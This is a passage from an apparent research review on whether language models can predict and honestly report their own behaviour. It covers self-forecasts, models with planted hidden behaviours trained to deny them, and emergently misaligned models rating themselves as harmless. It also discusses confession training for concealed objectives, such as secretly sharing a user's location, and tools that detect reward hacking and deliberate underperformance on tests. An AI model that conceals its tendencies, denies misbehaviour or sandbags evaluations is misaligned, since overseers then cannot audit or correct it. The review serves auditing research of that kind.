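In the paper's example, from the sycophancy evaluation, the researchers described the situation to Llama 3.3 70B and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. Llama predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions give no information about where it is weakest.

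The researchers then showed Llama the exact questions and the user's objections, and asked it to predict its response to each one. These predictions correlated at +0.20 with the measured rates, while the average rate at which the other models gave way in each subject correlated at +0.37. Llama tended to give way in the same subjects as the other models, so their average predicted its behaviour better than Llama did.

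### What the controls found

Across all the evaluations, the results followed the same pattern.

| Information given | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The average measured behaviour of the other models reached +0.53. Blandfort and Pawar use this average to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is shared with other models. It is not a practical alternative in a new situation, because someone first has to measure the other models there.

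Without these comparisons, +0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge, since it is slightly higher than the usual correlation between broad personality traits and behaviour in people. But a model's predictions can correlate positively with its behaviour just because they reflect which situations tend to make AI assistants in general misbehave. Similarly, a phrenologist could have told every client that he was more irritable when tired, and most would have agreed, even though the claim wasn't based on their skulls.

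Averaging alone could explain why the other models' answers, at +0.35, predicted the target model's behaviour better than its own answers did, because averaging cancels out individual errors. If ten models' answers each correlate at 0.25 with the target's behaviour and at 0.45 with one another, their average correlates with that behaviour at about 0.35.

A fairer test compares single models. Blandfort and Pawar correlated each model's item-by-item answers with its own behaviour and then with every other model's. The correlations averaged +0.27 and +0.25 respectively. This also addresses the objection that a model asked about AI agents in general might answer by imagining what it would do itself. If it did so accurately, its answers should fit its own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, but they fit it only slightly better.

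A false sign of self-knowledge can easily appear. In an earlier round of the study, used to choose the settings, models' answers fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour on tool misuse (+0.21) and factual knowledge (+0.17). Before scoring the final test, the researchers recorded that they expected the same result, but the advantages on that test were −0.11 and +0.03.

Models also showed no special self-knowledge when given their own records. When they saw their measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rest, they scored +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, scored +0.28. In a separate comparison, the six smaller models did equally well with their own records and one another's.

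### Which evaluations had something to reveal

A model can't show self-knowledge in an evaluation where every model behaves alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliably measured variation is particular to a model as:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / ceiling)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others. If r is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%.

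The share was only about 4% for factual knowledge, since models find the same subjects hard, so failing to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it. The share was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, but the final test of that evaluation had only seven conditions, too few for even a correlation of 0.7 to be statistically significant for one model. The models also had to predict a long exchange with a customer from its opening state, so a weak prediction may only mean that they could not guess how the exchange would unfold.

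The bias evaluation is a better test. It had 33 conditions and short questions that the models could see in full, and about 76% of the variation was model-specific. Models scored +0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

The models' item-by-item forecasts may contain a trace of self-knowledge. After the researchers removed what the other models' average behaviour could predict, the forecasts still correlated weakly with what remained, at +0.15 for bias, +0.21 for sycophancy and +0.12 overall. These correlations could also come from general insight into the items that is not reflected in the other models' average behaviour.

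The scoring also leaves out one kind of accurate self-description. In nine of the dropped pairings, the model never misbehaved in any condition, so there was no variation to predict. If GPT-5.5 says it won't blackmail anyone and never does, that correct prediction doesn't count towards its score.

The tool-misuse evaluation shows why such a promise is still poor evidence. All 12 entries denied that they would use the forbidden tools. In the final test, three never used them, while the other nine used them about 42% of the time on average. Nobody could have told from the answers which models to trust, as with the hypothetical assistants that all promised to refuse a harmful request.

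Models' behaviour in imitations of the tests did not reliably predict their behaviour in the real ones either. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from the descriptions, then ran the models through them. The results correlated with behaviour in the real evaluations at only +0.14. For the evaluation that includes blackmail, the correlation was +0.56, well above what any form of questioning achieved. But it fell to +0.27 when the scenario writer could see the real items, because the new scenarios matched the format of those items without recreating the pressure that made models misbehave.

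### A shift in the flattering direction

Asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general changed their predictions. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves (95% interval 11 to 19 points lower). When models were shown the exact items, the difference was 9 points. For factual knowledge, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the planned comparisons.

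Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about "you", removes much of the consistent understatement but doesn't give closer estimates. Over all the evaluations, the average size of the error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the question about "you". For reward hacking, models asked from a description underestimated their own rate by only 2 points, while their answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. The general question is still safer for a developer looking for danger, because its errors are less likely to be reassuring.

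Part of the shift may come from how models interpret the question. They often respond to a question about what they would do by stating a policy, such as "I would not", and giving a rate of exactly zero, whereas they estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In an experiment that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general.

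Describing the bad behaviour more plainly made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first estimated its rate of reward hacking at 75% on average. When the researchers explained that reward hacking meant picking the wrong answer for points, its estimate fell to zero.

The models might know their own tendencies but be unwilling to admit them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique for embarrassing subjects. The model reports only how many things on a list it would do, and the researchers compare its totals for lists with and without the sensitive item. The resulting predictions had zero correlation with behaviour. Questions that used slang and a reassurance that all models do this produced informative answers about tool misuse from only one model. These results make concealment a less likely explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully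 separate it from ignorance.

### Larger models and training on a model's own record

More capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves. In four evaluations that suited every model, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is wide enough to include a useful improvement. Across the 12 entries, general capability correlated at +0.48 with the accuracy of self-reports. This was not statistically significant, but it would matter if it held up in a larger sample. The study used only low-effort reasoning and did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

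Developers could try to teach a model about itself by fine-tuning it on records of its behaviour, but this training can also change the behaviour, because the same network produces both the behaviour and the self-description. Suppose a model gives way to users 40% of the time and a developer trains it to report "40%". If the training also lowers the rate to 30%, the new self-description is accurate only for the earlier model. The developer can measure the new rate and train the model again, but the self-description will be accurate only once retraining stops changing the behaviour.

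Blandfort and Pawar found this kind of movement when they fine-tuned four models to predict their own bias towards answering "yes". After training, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predicted and actual bias rose from +0.46 to +0.93, but its actual bias had shifted by about 27 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B's bias shifted by only 5 points.

Training also made some models more typical, and therefore easier for anyone to predict. Gemma's self-reports in the demographic bias evaluation improved by 0.41, but predictions of Gemma based on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.12. So at most 0.29 of the gain reflects better self-knowledge. None of the models improved consistently across the other evaluations.

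### The case for privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access, the special relationship people have with their own mental states, with the example that people do not need to watch themselves eat to find out that they are hungry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' inner workings, describes the equivalent hypothesis for language models, which is that a model asked in the right way can draw on internal information that an observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour.

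The best-known evidence for this is *Looking Inward*, a 2024 paper by Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would choose the option that brings more wealth. For each model, they also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), each model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it.

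Unlike a simple comparison of what models say with what they do, this experiment has a control, and the models passed it. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. Those differences alone could make the second model worse at predicting the first. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts. It adds that such results do not show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

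Someone who only wants a forecast needs to know which behaviours a model can predict more than why it can predict them. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the *Looking Inward* training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the score for its self-reports about rates of behaviour across situations hardly changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The researchers suggest that a model can work out its response to one prompt by processing that prompt, whereas no single pass through the network computes how often it gives way across hundreds of conversations. They have not tested this hypothesis inside a network.

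Other apparent cases of introspection have failed when researchers compared the model with other models. A model can write a sentence and then correctly say whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gave the prompt and the sentence to a different model. That model guessed equally well, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, because the clues were in the text. Similarly, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

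Singh and colleagues examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels computed from its own internal activity. They trained a simple classifier that saw only the input text, and it predicted the labels as well as the model did. In another type of experiment, researchers add a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. Earlier work found that Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an internal intervention in these trials too, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

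For Singh and colleagues, a model introspects only if it represents its internal states *as* its own, beyond using them to produce an answer. Self-prediction can be useful without meeting that standard, because a model could run through a situation and correctly report what it would do without monitoring itself.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Other models predicted a model's behaviour better when given its own explanations than when given explanations written by models from different families, even stronger ones. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which have no private reasoning to draw on. The explanations therefore pass a version of the other-model control. However, they explained behaviour that had already been observed, and a developer often needs a forecast for a situation the model has not yet faced.

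### Stated intentions and preferences that predicted choices

Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings. They object that these studies lack a baseline that predicts the behaviour without asking the model.

Kocielnik and colleagues report one of the stronger positive results. Models' attitudes to honesty correlated with their behaviour at +0.67 in the same conversation and at +0.53 when the task was in a separate one. The correlation for sycophancy, however, collapsed when the task was in a separate conversation.

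Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link across conversations when the researchers combined all the tasks. One was Llama 3.3 70B (+0.66), the model that predicted it would never give way to pushback. Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of one model under different prompts and settings, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations. A prompt that emphasises careful answers might change both attitudes and behaviour in much the same way in any model. To show that the honesty result is specific to the model, researchers would have to check whether its own answers predict its behaviour better than another model's answers under the same prompts do.

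*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports much higher accuracy. Seven models chose between many pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. A ranking fitted to each model's choices correctly predicted 94% of its choices between new pairs. This shows that the preferences were consistent, but the ranking was predicting choices from other choices of the same kind. If most models rank animals alike, another model's ranking might predict a model's choices nearly as well. The paper's subtitle also reports a "utility-behavior gap" between these preferences and what the models did in further experiments.

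Preferences can also change when a model has something to gain. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers in standard preference tests with their choices in strategic games. The models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff in the tests than in the games. They also all seemed to care a great deal about the environment in the tests, but substantially less in the games. A control that compared the models' answers with each other would not detect this error, because the answers were all misleading in the same direction.

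## Models with planted misbehaviour: what they admit and deny

To check a model's description of itself, researchers usually have to measure its behaviour first, and the measurement may miss something. If they instead train a behaviour into the model on purpose, they know the right answer before they ask. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that when misbehaviour arises naturally, the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control.

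Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can keep a copy without it and compare how the two describe themselves. Gall could not run a comparable test, because he had no way to make a reckless man cautious and then feel whether his skull had changed.

### Habits that models learned from examples alone

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without naming it. Some models saw only examples of risky decisions. When asked to describe their predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, these models gave answers such as "Risk-seeking", as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports. A model that had learned to write code with security holes could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

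These models could not have copied the descriptions from their fine-tuning data, because the data contained only the behaviour. A later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, also described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, is even harder to explain without self-knowledge. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for each feature of an option. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A general idea of how AI models behave accounted for most of the apparent self-knowledge in Blandfort and Pawar's study, but it would not help a model guess weights that were chosen at random.

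Models are much worse at describing a planted behaviour when it appears only under a narrow condition, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite earlier work that found this and suggested that fine-tuning of this kind can act like a constant push on the network's internal activity, whatever the prompt. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) supports that explanation. It found that a very small adapter (a set of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged network) or one fixed pattern added to the network's activity was enough to produce accurate self-descriptions.

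If that account is right, the push that makes a model choose the risky lottery also makes it more likely to call itself risk-seeking, so the model does not have to inspect itself to describe itself accurately. The account also explains why triggers matter. A push that comes only after a certain phrase will be absent when someone asks a general question about the model's habits.

### Emergent misalignment and self-ratings

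Betley and another group of colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. This is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Other researchers have since produced it with wrong answers to trivia questions and with bad medical or financial advice. One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that someone who quietly sabotages a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so training a model on sabotage makes it more likely to act as a malicious character in general.

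Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such models' self-descriptions reflect the change. They fine-tuned one copy of each of three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on 800 wrong trivia answers and another on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained the first copy on correct answers to the same questions and the second on secure code. Counting the three originals and the copies before and after retraining, they had 15 models.

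To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave every model 320 provocative prompts, ten times each, and kept the most harmful reply to each prompt. GPT-4.1 scored these replies, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The models also rated themselves on six scales, such as harmless to harmful and good to evil. They did so in four formats, because answers in a single format might reflect a habit of choosing one option. In one format, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

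The original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness and rated themselves at about 0.04. The averages for the others were:

| Training | Harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Ranking the 15 models by harmfulness and by self-rating gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This is one of the strongest reported links between self-description and conduct, and the models rated themselves without first being shown examples of their own misbehaviour. However, all 15 are versions of the same three models, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent models would.

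The self-ratings were least useful for judging whether retraining had worked. Retraining cut the full-size trivia model's harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18. Mini and nano had started at 0.60 and 0.73, and the averages imply that they still scored about 0.55 afterwards. Yet the average self-rating of the three sizes dropped from 0.62 to 0.14. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought that retraining had nearly fixed all three.

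Part of that gap may come from the way Vaugrante and colleagues measured harmfulness. A model that replies harmfully one time in five has about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Its worst replies would give it a high harmfulness score, even though it could fairly describe itself as mostly harmless. A developer would still want to know that a fifth of its replies are harmful.

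### Harmful models that call themselves harmless

Two months later, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, reported that the link depends on the subject of the bad examples. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of bad example. They then showed each resulting model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly harmless and one clearly harmful, and asked which it resembled more.

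| Bad examples | Chose the harmful AI | Prompts with a harmful reply in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were among the most harmful of the six, and both chose the description of the harmless system every time. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply, choosing the harmful description in 76–95% of cases after training on financial, sports or medical advice and in 1–14% after training on the other three.

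This result can be consistent with the earlier study, in which training on insecure code raised the models' self-ratings. Weckauff and colleagues also collected self-ratings, and the three Qwen models that always chose the harmless description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, up from 0.04 before fine-tuning. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had averaged 0.36. A rating of 0.36 is a large rise but is still in the harmless half of the scale, so a model that has to choose between two descriptions can pick the harmless one every time.

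The two studies differ mainly in the form of the question. A developer who compared a model's self-ratings before and after fine-tuning would have noticed a change, but one who asked only which description fitted better would have passed three very harmful models as safe.

In another test, the researchers showed each model one of its own replies beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on risky financial advice claimed 99% of its very harmful replies. The insecure-code model claimed only 14% of its very harmful replies but 97% of its harmless ones. Because the alternative always had the opposite level of harm, a model that picked the harmful reply each time would claim all its harmful replies and none of its harmless ones. Like the two descriptions, the results therefore show which kind of assistant each model presents itself as, but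 not whether it can recognise its own writing.

Weckauff and colleagues doubt that even accurate self-reports show introspection. A model that has taken on a malicious character can call itself malicious because the character would say so, without any access to its own workings. The report is accurate as long as the character matches the model's conduct. Their early analysis of the models' internal activity suggests that harmful behaviour and self-description can vary independently. Nobody yet knows why training on bad medical advice changes both while training on bad legal advice mostly changes behaviour, so a developer can't tell in advance whether a new dataset will change a model's self-description along with its behaviour.

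### AuditBench and the models that learned to deny

Unlike these models, the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) went through training that discouraged them from confessing. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours show up in many replies, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in particular situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

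Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from documents describing PRISM-4 behaving that way. Before the models were trained not to confess, all the document-trained ones confessed often when the researchers questioned them, but most of the conversation-trained ones did not confess reliably.

Sheshadri and colleagues take the early confessions as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviour. A simpler explanation for the document-trained models is that they repeated their training documents about PRISM-4. The conversation-trained models are closer to those in *Tell me about yourself* because they learned only from examples. Their patchy confessions suggest that models that learn a habit from examples are not always able or ready to describe it.

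Further training then made confessions much rarer in both groups, but every model still showed its planted behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama. Because training can change a model's self-report without removing the behaviour, a denial from a model with an unknown training history is weak evidence that it lacks the behaviour.

### What ordinary conversation gave away

Sheshadri and colleagues then had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each of the 56 models. It could chat with the model, change its instructions and hold long conversations. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

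Ten guesses is generous, because an investigator that always listed flattery, giving in to users and encouraging emotional attachment would be right about three of the 14 behaviours, or 21% of the models, without talking to any of them. The 35.5% is useful only to the extent that it goes beyond such stock guesses.

The investigator's success varied widely with the behaviour. It reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, because the models did these things in ordinary replies. It found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs. One type of model was sceptical of AI regulation only when specific laws came up, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs.

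Style was therefore a good guide to stylistic dispositions. Someone who reads a flattering reply and concludes that the model flatters people has observed the disposition directly. But nothing in AuditBench supports concluding from the same reply that the model has no secret loyalties. A model that promotes Russia's interests in policy discussions can write in an ordinary style when it helps with a recipe.

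One planted value, a strong concern for animal welfare, did come out in ordinary chat, and the investigator identified it in 60 of 64 runs. But these models also withheld information from users who might harm animals, so a suitable request could expose the value through the model's behaviour. Someone judging a model should therefore make requests that would bring a suspected value into play, and pay less attention to how pleasantly the model replies.

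The best tool raised the investigator's success rate to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many openings, which the target then continued as plain text rather than as chat. Nearly all the benefit came from the document-trained models, where success reached 86.6% or 82.6%, depending on how the researchers had trained them not to confess. The overall figure implies a rate of only about 31% for the conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may well produce similar text when it continues plain text, so this tool probably recovered training material more than it uncovered hidden motives. On the conversation-trained models with the more effective training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

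### Teaching a model to own up

Training may be able to make a model's self-reports more honest as well as less. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. None of the exchanges mentioned secret aims.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in its instructions and an order to keep that objective confidential. In one task, the model had to plan a day trip for a group while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

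Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied its hidden objective. The fine-tuned version nearly always admitted it, and when it had no hidden objective, it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. The F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most real cases and raises few false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the ordinary model.

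A further experiment suggests that the training affected honesty in particular. The researchers chose exam questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gives the same wrong answer, so its beliefs differed from the truth. Training it to "admit" errors according to the true answers removed most of the effect, while training it to answer according to its own mistaken beliefs restored much of it. The model seems to have carried over to the new tasks a habit of saying what it believes.

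The result still falls short of a test of values. The hidden objectives were in the model's instructions, so to confess, it only had to report that text. It confessed whether or not it had carried the objective out. Li and colleagues warn that a model might pursue an objective learned in training without being able to put it into words. The fine-tuning also reduced how often the model followed its standing instructions when they conflicted with a user's request, from 72% to 61%. The order to keep the secret was one of those instructions, so some of the new honesty may have been disobedience, although the researchers think this was not the main cause.

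The wording of the question also mattered. The model was least forthcoming when the researchers asked whether its responses had been harmful. This may be partly because some of the objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. The researchers also suspect that earlier training makes models especially reluctant to describe themselves with words like "unsafe". The fine-tuning did not stop the model from pursuing hidden objectives, so it helps only if someone asks about them.

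### A reviewer inside the model

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that stays off while the model answers, leaving the model's normal behaviour unchanged. They then switch it on, and the model reviews its reply in a second, more candid persona, ending with a pass or a fail.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit fictional quirks in the system that had supposedly scored its answers during training. One such quirk was giving higher scores to answers that mention the populations of countries. The model was also trained to deny exploiting these quirks.

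| Reviewer | Bad replies it caught | Good replies it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The important comparison is with ordinary Llama, which had only the text to go on. It caught nearly half of the bad replies, so a fair amount of the misbehaviour was visible from outside, and it might have caught more with the adapter's training as a reviewer. The written reviews are stronger evidence of inside knowledge, because they often named the fictional quirk behind a reply and sometimes the invented study that described it, and an outsider could not have known about either.

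Half of the replies in this test were bad. Far fewer would be bad in everyday use, so a larger share of the reviewer's alarms would be false. If 1 reply in 100 were bad, a reviewer with these error rates would raise about five false alarms for every correct one.

Dietz and colleagues list other limits. Most of their figures come from this one test model. The reviewer was poor at spotting made-up statistics unless they had trained it on that specific fault, perhaps because a model that invents a figure may not represent it as false. Another AI could also persuade the reviewer to approve harmful replies, after about four attempts on average.

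### Confident reports of behaviour that was not there

Honesty training can also produce false confessions. One AuditBench tool altered models' internal activity in the direction that distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones. The models then often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with a more powerful method. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a single adapter to make each model describe its own. They then attached it to the 56 AuditBench models, which were not used to train it. With the adapter, 50 of them gave at least some correct descriptions, and an investigator that used it succeeded 59% of the time. The paper gives 53% for the next best method, but AuditBench's current figure for its own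 best tool is 58.0%, which leaves almost no advantage.

The adapter also helped identify two models that deliberately underperform on tests, which earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. Some form of deliberate underperformance was reported in 33.0% of its answers about these models, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform. One such report therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose. If a tenth of all models did this, a model with one such report would have about a 19% chance of being among them.

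Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often reports behaviours when there are none to find, usually ones from its own training. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter on eight new models, seven with a planted behaviour and one without. It was nearly perfect on some and useless on others, and it was hard to tell in advance which. It always succeeded with a model that slips French phrases into its English replies, but never with one that switches to French entirely. Where it failed completely, more than 95% of its answers described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have.

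Their own method trains a new adapter for each model on the data that produced its behaviour. It found something correct in all seven models, but 29% of its answers were still made up, compared with 59% for the earlier adapter. They also applied it to one model at several stages of learning its behaviour. Correct reports became common only once the model had learned the behaviour. The training data was the same throughout, so the adapter was picking up something about the model, not just summarising the data.

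### Do planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones?

All this evidence is useful only if planted behaviours are reasonably like those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the behaviours they planted are easier to find. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of what a model represents, and tools can sometimes read that change directly. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out.

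Researchers studying self-reports can also make the opposite error, by mistaking a damaged model for one that is hiding something. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models from two published collections and found that planting the misbehaviour had often damaged them. In one collection, the models' chat quality fell to about 86% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their reasoning fell to 47% on a scale where the original scores 100%. One of these models had learned to answer only yes or no about whether to buy a car, and when the researchers asked it to explain, it gave no reasons. That could look like concealment, but its training may just have stopped it from writing full sentences.

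An adapter normally learns to report what fine-tuning has added to a familiar model. In an experiment closer to the natural case, Shenoy and colleagues started from a model that already had a planted behaviour, and trained the adapter on top of it without ever mentioning that behaviour. The share of answers that described it correctly fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Without an adapter, the models had never described their planted behaviours when questioned, so the adapter still helped, but a trait that has been part of a model all along appears harder to bring out than a recent addition.

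In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested for both planted and unplanned behaviours using one method that does not rely on the model's self-description. They fine-tuned a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in its repertoire should learn it more easily. The method distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matching models without them, which ten ways of provoking the models had failed to do.

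The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional false claims to have run code. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, the model made such claims at 64% of the level that full training produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts at the user and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had ever found in this model. However, an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and the researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

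Emergent misalignment falls between the two, because researchers plant the wrong trivia answers but not the dangerous advice that follows. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested three models whose narrow training had changed their behaviour more broadly in this way, including one that learned to link numbers with former German cities and began to express German nationalism unprompted. Without an adapter, none of the three described its broader behaviour correctly. With an adapter, the model trained on false trivia gave 500 answers, and an automated judge accepted 420 of them as describing a general tendency to say false things. Across the models, independent raters upheld only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classed as general.

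## What a warm tone predicts

The flattery planted in the AuditBench models was easy to find in their ordinary chat, but people usually infer more from a friendly tone than a habit of flattery. They may infer that the assistant means well or that its answers are reliable. Researchers have measured how much tone affects trust, and have trained models to sound warmer to see what else changed.

### What people infer from warmth

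Psychologists often describe first impressions along two dimensions: warmth, which is whether someone seems to mean well, and competence. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, had 400 Americans play a game in which they could send up to 10 tokens to another player. The tokens tripled on the way, and the other player decided how many to return. People sent an average of 6.32 tokens to an AI agent described as wanting "what's best for you", and 3.47 to one described as wanting what was best for itself. For human players, the averages were 6.31 and 4.85, so the stated intentions made a bigger difference for AI agents than for people. But the researchers told participants those intentions outright, so the experiment doesn't show whether people infer them from tone.

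In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people, most of them young, talk to versions of Gemini 2.0 with three levels of warmth and three of competence. Raising warmth from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 0.60 points on a 7-point scale, while doing the same for competence increased it by 2.31. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more human, but competence did not. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) suggests how seeming human might affect trust. Its complimentary chatbot gave people a stronger sense of being with someone (4.10, against 3.56 for a neutral one), and that sense was associated with higher trust.

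Competence is harder to judge when people don't know the right answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. Some participants got the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". They agreed with the wrong answers more often than the others did, although everyone could search the web.

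The same researchers got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). An assistant gave all 407 participants the same arguments against experts' advice on a flood-protection budget. Greetings, praise and emojis did not detectably change how much people trusted the assistant. On their own, they made it less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Warmth had no detectable effect on decisions either. Whatever the tone, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

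The effect of tone on trust is therefore fairly small and depends on the task. It is more worrying in the first of these two experiments, where people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Four personas of one model

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared people's impressions of a model with its reliability. They used GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and with three personas. The "objective" persona had to put accuracy first while staying respectful, the "soft" persona had to be supportive and criticise gently, and the "hard" persona had to agree with the user even if that made its answers less accurate.

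| Persona | Replies that affirm the user | Disputes where it cleared both sides of blame | Correct answers after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 19% | 82% |
| No instructions | 78% | 25% | 60% |
| Soft | 94% | 41% | 45% |
| Hard | 94% | 63% | 9% |

The soft and hard personas affirmed users equally often, but the soft one gave five times as many correct answers under pressure. Judging them by how affirming they sounded would not have shown which was more reliable. All four versions scored 53–54% on knowledge questions without pushback, so the personas changed how readily the model yielded to pushback without changing its knowledge.

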